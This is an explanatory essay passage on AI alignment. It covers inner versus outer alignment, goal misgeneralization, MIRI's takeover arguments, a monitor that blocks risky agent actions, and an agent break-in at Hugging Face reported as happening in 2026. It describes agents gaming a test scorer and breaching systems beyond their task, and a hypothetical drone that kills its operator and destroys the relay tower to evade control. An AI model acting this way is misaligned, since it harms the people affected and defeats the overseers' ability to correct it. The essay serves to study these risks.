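A machine that valued sea life for its own sake would have a reason to reject the catalyst. The loss of oxygen could leave large parts of the deep ocean unable to support fish, and whales and seals breathe the same air as people. By rejecting the catalyst, the machine might save everybody in Rotterdam and La Paz without considering them.

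The climate example is harder, because many wild animals might do well without people. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that replacing the world's power stations is worth 6 to ecosystems and 5 to people, while removing the people is worth 10 to ecosystems and −1,000 to people. A machine that counts only ecosystems would choose the second plan, by 10 to 6. If it counts both equally, the first plan scores 11 and the second −990. Ecosystems would have to count for more than 250 times as much as people for the machine to choose the second plan again.

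A machine that valued only ecosystems could well be dangerous, like Archos in *Robopocalypse*. The danger would come from its makers leaving people out of its objective, and removing ecosystems from the objective wouldn't fix that.

Russell's remedy is a better place to challenge him on the value of nature. Its first principle makes satisfying human preferences the machine's only objective. Whales would then count only as far as people cared about them, which might be quite a lot. Someone who thinks whales matter even if nobody cares about them has a real disagreement with that principle.

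## Whether a badly stated goal is still the main worry

The machines in the ocean and climate examples faithfully pursue the objectives people give them. Some researchers doubt that anybody now knows how to build such a machine. Engineers choose an objective for a modern AI system, and a training process adjusts the system's internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, but nobody writes the goal directly into the system. The system may learn a goal that earned good scores in training but that nobody stated. In that case, even a flawless request to repair the oceans might not protect people.

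### How a second objective can appear

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) set out this problem four months before Russell's book appeared. It calls a system an *optimizer* if the system searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because although it keeps water in a bottle, its designer did all the searching. A trained neural network might be like the bottle cap, or it might do some searching of its own.

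A network that searches has its own objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the *mesa-objective*. The *base objective* is the one programmers use to score the network during training. Programmers don't specify the mesa-objective, which is whatever training found that produced good scores. Hubinger and colleagues therefore divide alignment into two problems. *Outer alignment* means making the base objective match what the programmers intend, and *inner alignment* means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Russell's ocean example is a failure of outer alignment.

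To illustrate an inner failure, they imagine an agent that learns to get through mazes in which every door happens to be red. It scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but a goal of reaching anything red would earn the same scores. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may head for the doors or, just as skilfully, for the red objects.

The ocean example can be changed to work in the same way. Suppose engineers write an objective that leaves nothing out. They train a machine on thousands of tanks of seawater, and it scores 1 only if the pH, the air and every creature in the tank are healthy at the end. The water happens to be clear in every healthy tank and cloudy in the rest, so a machine that had learned to seek clear water would score as well as one that had learned the intended goal.

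| Situation | Score by the engineers' objective | Score by the learned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Training tank, still acidified | 0 | 0 |
| Training tank, repaired | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy sea, cloudy with plankton | 1 | 0 |
| Clear sea, all plankton dead | 0 | 1 |

At sea, this machine would kill the plankton, and most of the animals that depend on them would starve. The engineers couldn't prevent this by adding fish or oxygen to the objective, because both are already in it. They would have had to include some healthy tanks with cloudy water in the training examples.

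Something similar has happened in a real but harmless system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a video-game agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives several more examples from deep learning. It defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which a program competently pursues an undesired goal that worked well in training but works badly in new situations.

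The word "competently" matters because *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this failure from plain incompetence in unfamiliar conditions. A system might predict the results of its actions and then score them. Better predictions would make it less clumsy, but if the scoring is biased, they would also make it better at reaching the wrong goal. So greater ability can make things worse, as Russell argued, even when nobody has worded anything badly.

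### What Yudkowsky and Soares say about careless wishes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the learned goal central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", and *Resources for Chapter 4* provides online answers to accompany it. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Hubinger and colleagues' work.

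Yudkowsky had earlier written a careless-wish story. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he imagines an Outcome Pump, which resets time until events suit its user's stated wish. The pump is set to make any future in which the user presses its regret button extremely unlikely. A burning beam falls on the user before he can reach the button, so by the pump's measure the result is excellent. In 2018, Nautilus also used an old wish story in the title of an interview with Soares. *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”* refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse plays the sorcerer's apprentice.

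MIRI now thinks stories about badly stated goals describe the less fundamental half of the problem. MIRI's *The Problem* associates outer alignment with the warning "be careful what you wish for", and inner alignment with stories about summoning a demon that won't obey. It argues that developers aren't on course for a catastrophe caused by a careless wish, because they are extremely far from being able to "make wishes" with a superintelligent system. In the interview *How to Stop an AI Apocalypse*, Soares agrees that it would be hard to find a safe wish to give a genie that did exactly what you said, but calls this "so much of a nicer problem than the problem we have".

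The strongest criticism appears in a comment under *AI Fables*, a forum post that asks for short stories about AI. The post says that tales of djinn and golems can teach people about outer alignment, and asks for a fable that would do the same for inner alignment. The commenter, who is probably Yudkowsky, says he wrote "neutral-genie stories" himself before deep learning became dominant. He now calls them a "mindsink", because nobody knows how to give a superintelligent machine particular preferences that would survive as it became smarter. Somebody replied that the stories still show why it matters to get a wish right, and that people may yet learn to give machines particular goals. This reply is a reasonable defence of the ocean example, provided nobody takes the example as a description of how engineers build AI now.

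### The evidence for unwanted goals

MIRI's main evidence that training produces unwanted goals comes from evolution. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat rather than a concern for genes. That taste worked well until people invented fast food. Similarly, they had plenty of children until they invented birth control.

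Soares uses the comparison to answer people who find today's helpful chatbots reassuring. Developers may have succeeded in making AI care about helping people, or the systems may have other drives that overlapped with helpfulness in training. He argues that we would see helpful chatbots in either case, so their helpfulness is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

Suppose, for example, you consider the two theories equally likely, and both predict that a chatbot will be helpful in 99 per cent of conversations. The theories stay equally likely however many helpful conversations you see. Now suppose the theory of good goals predicts a certain odd behaviour in 1 per cent of conversations and the rival theory predicts it in 4 per cent. Seeing that behaviour once makes the rival theory four times as likely as the other, or 80 per cent likely.

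Soares pays most attention to the odd cases. In one, a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, although it will say, if asked, that somebody with those symptoms should get some sleep. In another, a chatbot invents court cases for a legal brief after being told not to make anything up. He suspects that its early training to predict text left it with a drive to write like a lawyer, which overrides the instruction.

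These cases are evidence, but nobody knows the percentages needed to judge how much they should count. The invented court cases could also be due to incompetence, since a system may be bad at telling what it knows from what sounds right. The flattery is harder to explain that way, but Soares admits that the line between a bad objective and a badly learned one is "blurry" here. Developers reward answers that users like, and users may like flattery. If so, the developers may have asked for the wrong thing, which would make the flattering chatbot more like the Midas example than the demon example.

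The comparison with evolution has limits too. Hubinger and colleagues use it, pointing to people who decide not to have children, but warn that they don't expect it to "live up to intense scrutiny". Developers can test a system and retrain it if it develops the wrong drives, whereas natural selection had no such way to correct the human sweet tooth. Soares replies that retraining often replaces one set of strange drives with another. His example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an attempt to make it less "woke". According to *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another of the book's online answers, Musk asked for a "truth-seeking" AI and got one that he admitted was "too eager to please and be manipulated". Musk had worried that AI would absorb its makers' attitudes, but Grok didn't reliably absorb even the aim he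 announced. This is good evidence that developers have poor control over what training produces, but much weaker evidence that the result would be deadly.

### People in the way of something else

The climate machine removes people because they raise the number it has to lower. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the goal may have nothing to do with people. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, also from the book's website, describes a system with many motives that have little in common with human ones. Soares told Clearer Thinking that such a system would seek more sunlight and computers for its own purposes, and that people would die as a side effect, "like ants dying under skyscrapers". Hawking's anthill makes the same comparison, though his builder was working on green energy.

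Soares explains the reasoning in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. The AI could take the energy in the living world as well as the far greater energy in the sun, and people would freeze if it took the sun. It would also have a reason to target people directly, because anyone who has built one superintelligence might build a rival. Soares's account therefore includes harm as a means as well as harm as a side effect, but the AI would target people because they threaten its plan, not because they cause a problem it was asked to solve.

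In a reply, a critic accepts that an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, but puts the chance nearer to 50 per cent than 99. The critic estimates that sparing people would take only between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources, so even a very slight preference for keeping them alive could be enough. People would spend far more than a trillionth of their own resources, about $100 a year for all of humanity, on preserving the environment or on strangers they mostly don't care about. The critic thinks war between AI systems is a more likely reason for people to die, because a delay of a few days could then decide who won.

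Soares answers that his post is only about a completely indifferent AI. He thinks making an AI care about people a tiny bit, in a way that lasted as it grew more capable, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He adds on the podcast that slight care might not be much comfort, since people cared somewhat about wolves and turned them into dogs.

The critic also thinks that by-products of rapid industrialisation could wreck the Earth's climate, and finds this much more plausible than an AI dismantling the sun. Much as in the ocean example, people would die because a machine had spoiled the air or the climate as a by-product, but nobody would have asked it to repair anything.

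### Why stating the goal is still hard

Bengio and colleagues still treat the wording of a goal as a central problem. Two years after Bengio's essay about the virus, they call misspecification a "fundamental difficulty" and explain it with the story of King Midas. Their own example is a request to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases, which an AI could satisfy by eliminating all life. This is Russell and Norvig's example with disease in place of suffering, so researchers who are familiar with learned goals still use the old scenario.

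Bengio and colleagues argue that a foolproof specification might have to spell out an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. If a plan can affect or spare each of 30 things, there are 2³⁰ possible combinations, or just over a billion. A short rule would often cover most of them, but nobody can be sure in advance that it covers them all. They conclude that people will have to accept less than a complete guarantee, as they do in aviation, where regulators aim to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours.

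They also say that either kind of failure would be enough to cause disaster. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that engineers have a 50 per cent chance of stating the objective correctly, and training has a 2 per cent chance of producing a system that pursues it. If the two are independent, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 per cent. A perfect objective would raise this to only 2 per cent, but perfect training would raise it to 50 per cent. MIRI's case for putting inner alignment first is in effect that the real numbers, which nobody has measured, are something like these. If they were the other way round, improving the objective would help far more than improving training.

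Bengio and colleagues propose a safeguard that could help with both failures. A separate AI with no goals of its own would check each action an agent proposed. It would consider every plausible meaning of the safety rules and block the action if, under any of them, the chance of breaking the rules exceeded a set limit.

Suppose the rule for the ocean machine is "do no harm" and the limit is 1 per cent. If "harm" means only deliberate attacks, the catalyst passes. If it includes making the air worse to breathe, the catalyst is certain to break the rule, so the checker blocks it. The checker would also block the clear-water machine's plan to kill the plankton, whatever goal led to it. But any plan to treat the whole sea would probably count as harm under some plausible meaning, so a strict checker might allow nothing. The checker would also have to predict the effects correctly, which brings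 back the difficulty of noticing the effect on oxygen.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running on them. This is the attack that Hinton mentioned to *The Atlantic*. The agents may have been trying to raise their scores by finding out how the test's scorer worked.

A test score is useful because it indicates something else, in this case how well the agents handle security tasks. Raising the score by studying the scorer makes it a less useful measure, though the agents did reveal a good deal about their skill at breaking into companies. Wiener's bottle factory went wrong in a similar way, when it kept making more bottles long after more bottles had stopped meaning more profit.

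But the incident isn't a case of a noble goal taken literally. The agents weren't trying to save the oceans or otherwise help people, and nobody's request, however badly worded, required access to Hugging Face. If they were studying the scorer, literal-mindedness doesn't explain their behaviour either. A genie attends only to the words of the wish, whereas such agents would be more like students who study the examiner instead of the subject.

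Even then, the fault could lie in the objective, if training rewarded agents for high scores however they got them. Or it could lie in what the agents learned, if they picked up an interest in scorers that nobody intended and carried it into a new situation. Both explanations predict much the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the break-in alone which is right.

*AI Fables* already included an American air force colonel's account of a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. The colonel later explained that this was a thought experiment and nobody had run it. In his account, the drone killed the operator who kept telling it not to fire. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages. The drone follows the same pattern as Russell's self-driving car. Unlike the drone scenario, the Hugging Face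 attack happened, though it is less tidy as a story.

### Which current worries the ocean example covers

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists poorly specified objectives along with unexpected generalization, harmful human use and unsafe institutional incentives, all of which can make a system dangerous without it being malicious. Bengio and colleagues add *reward hacking*, in which an AI exploits loopholes in an imperfect goal, and *reward tampering*, in which it takes control of the mechanism that rewards it. The ocean example illustrates some of these problems much better than others.

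| Worry | What goes wrong | Would a perfectly stated objective prevent it? | Does the ocean example illustrate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified objective | The objective omits or misstates something people value | Yes, if the system learns it | Yes |
| Reward hacking | The system exploits a loophole | Yes, if the system learns it | Partly |
| Goal misgeneralization | The system learns a different goal that also worked in training | No | No |
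| Reward tampering | The system takes over whatever rewards it | No | No |
| Harmful human use | Somebody directs the system to do damage | No | No |
| Unsafe institutional incentives | An organisation releases the system without enough care | No | Only by implication |

The last row is "only by implication" because somebody must have given the ocean machine the power to treat the whole sea, but Russell doesn't say who or why. Competition between companies might be the reason, and wording the goal better wouldn't remove that competition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also warns that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe doesn't establish the other steps. The examples of a coin in a video game and a break-in at a company show that agents can pursue something their makers didn't want, but not that an agent could overcome every attempt to stop it.

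The careless-wish story still fits current AI quite well when somebody types a request. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* uses the story this way, with the example of Tithonus, who received immortality but not youth and withered without being able to die. If a user asks an AI to repair the sea and forgets to mention oxygen, the mistake is hers. But she has usually had no part in training the system, and if it had learned to pursue clear water instead, no wording of her request would have helped.
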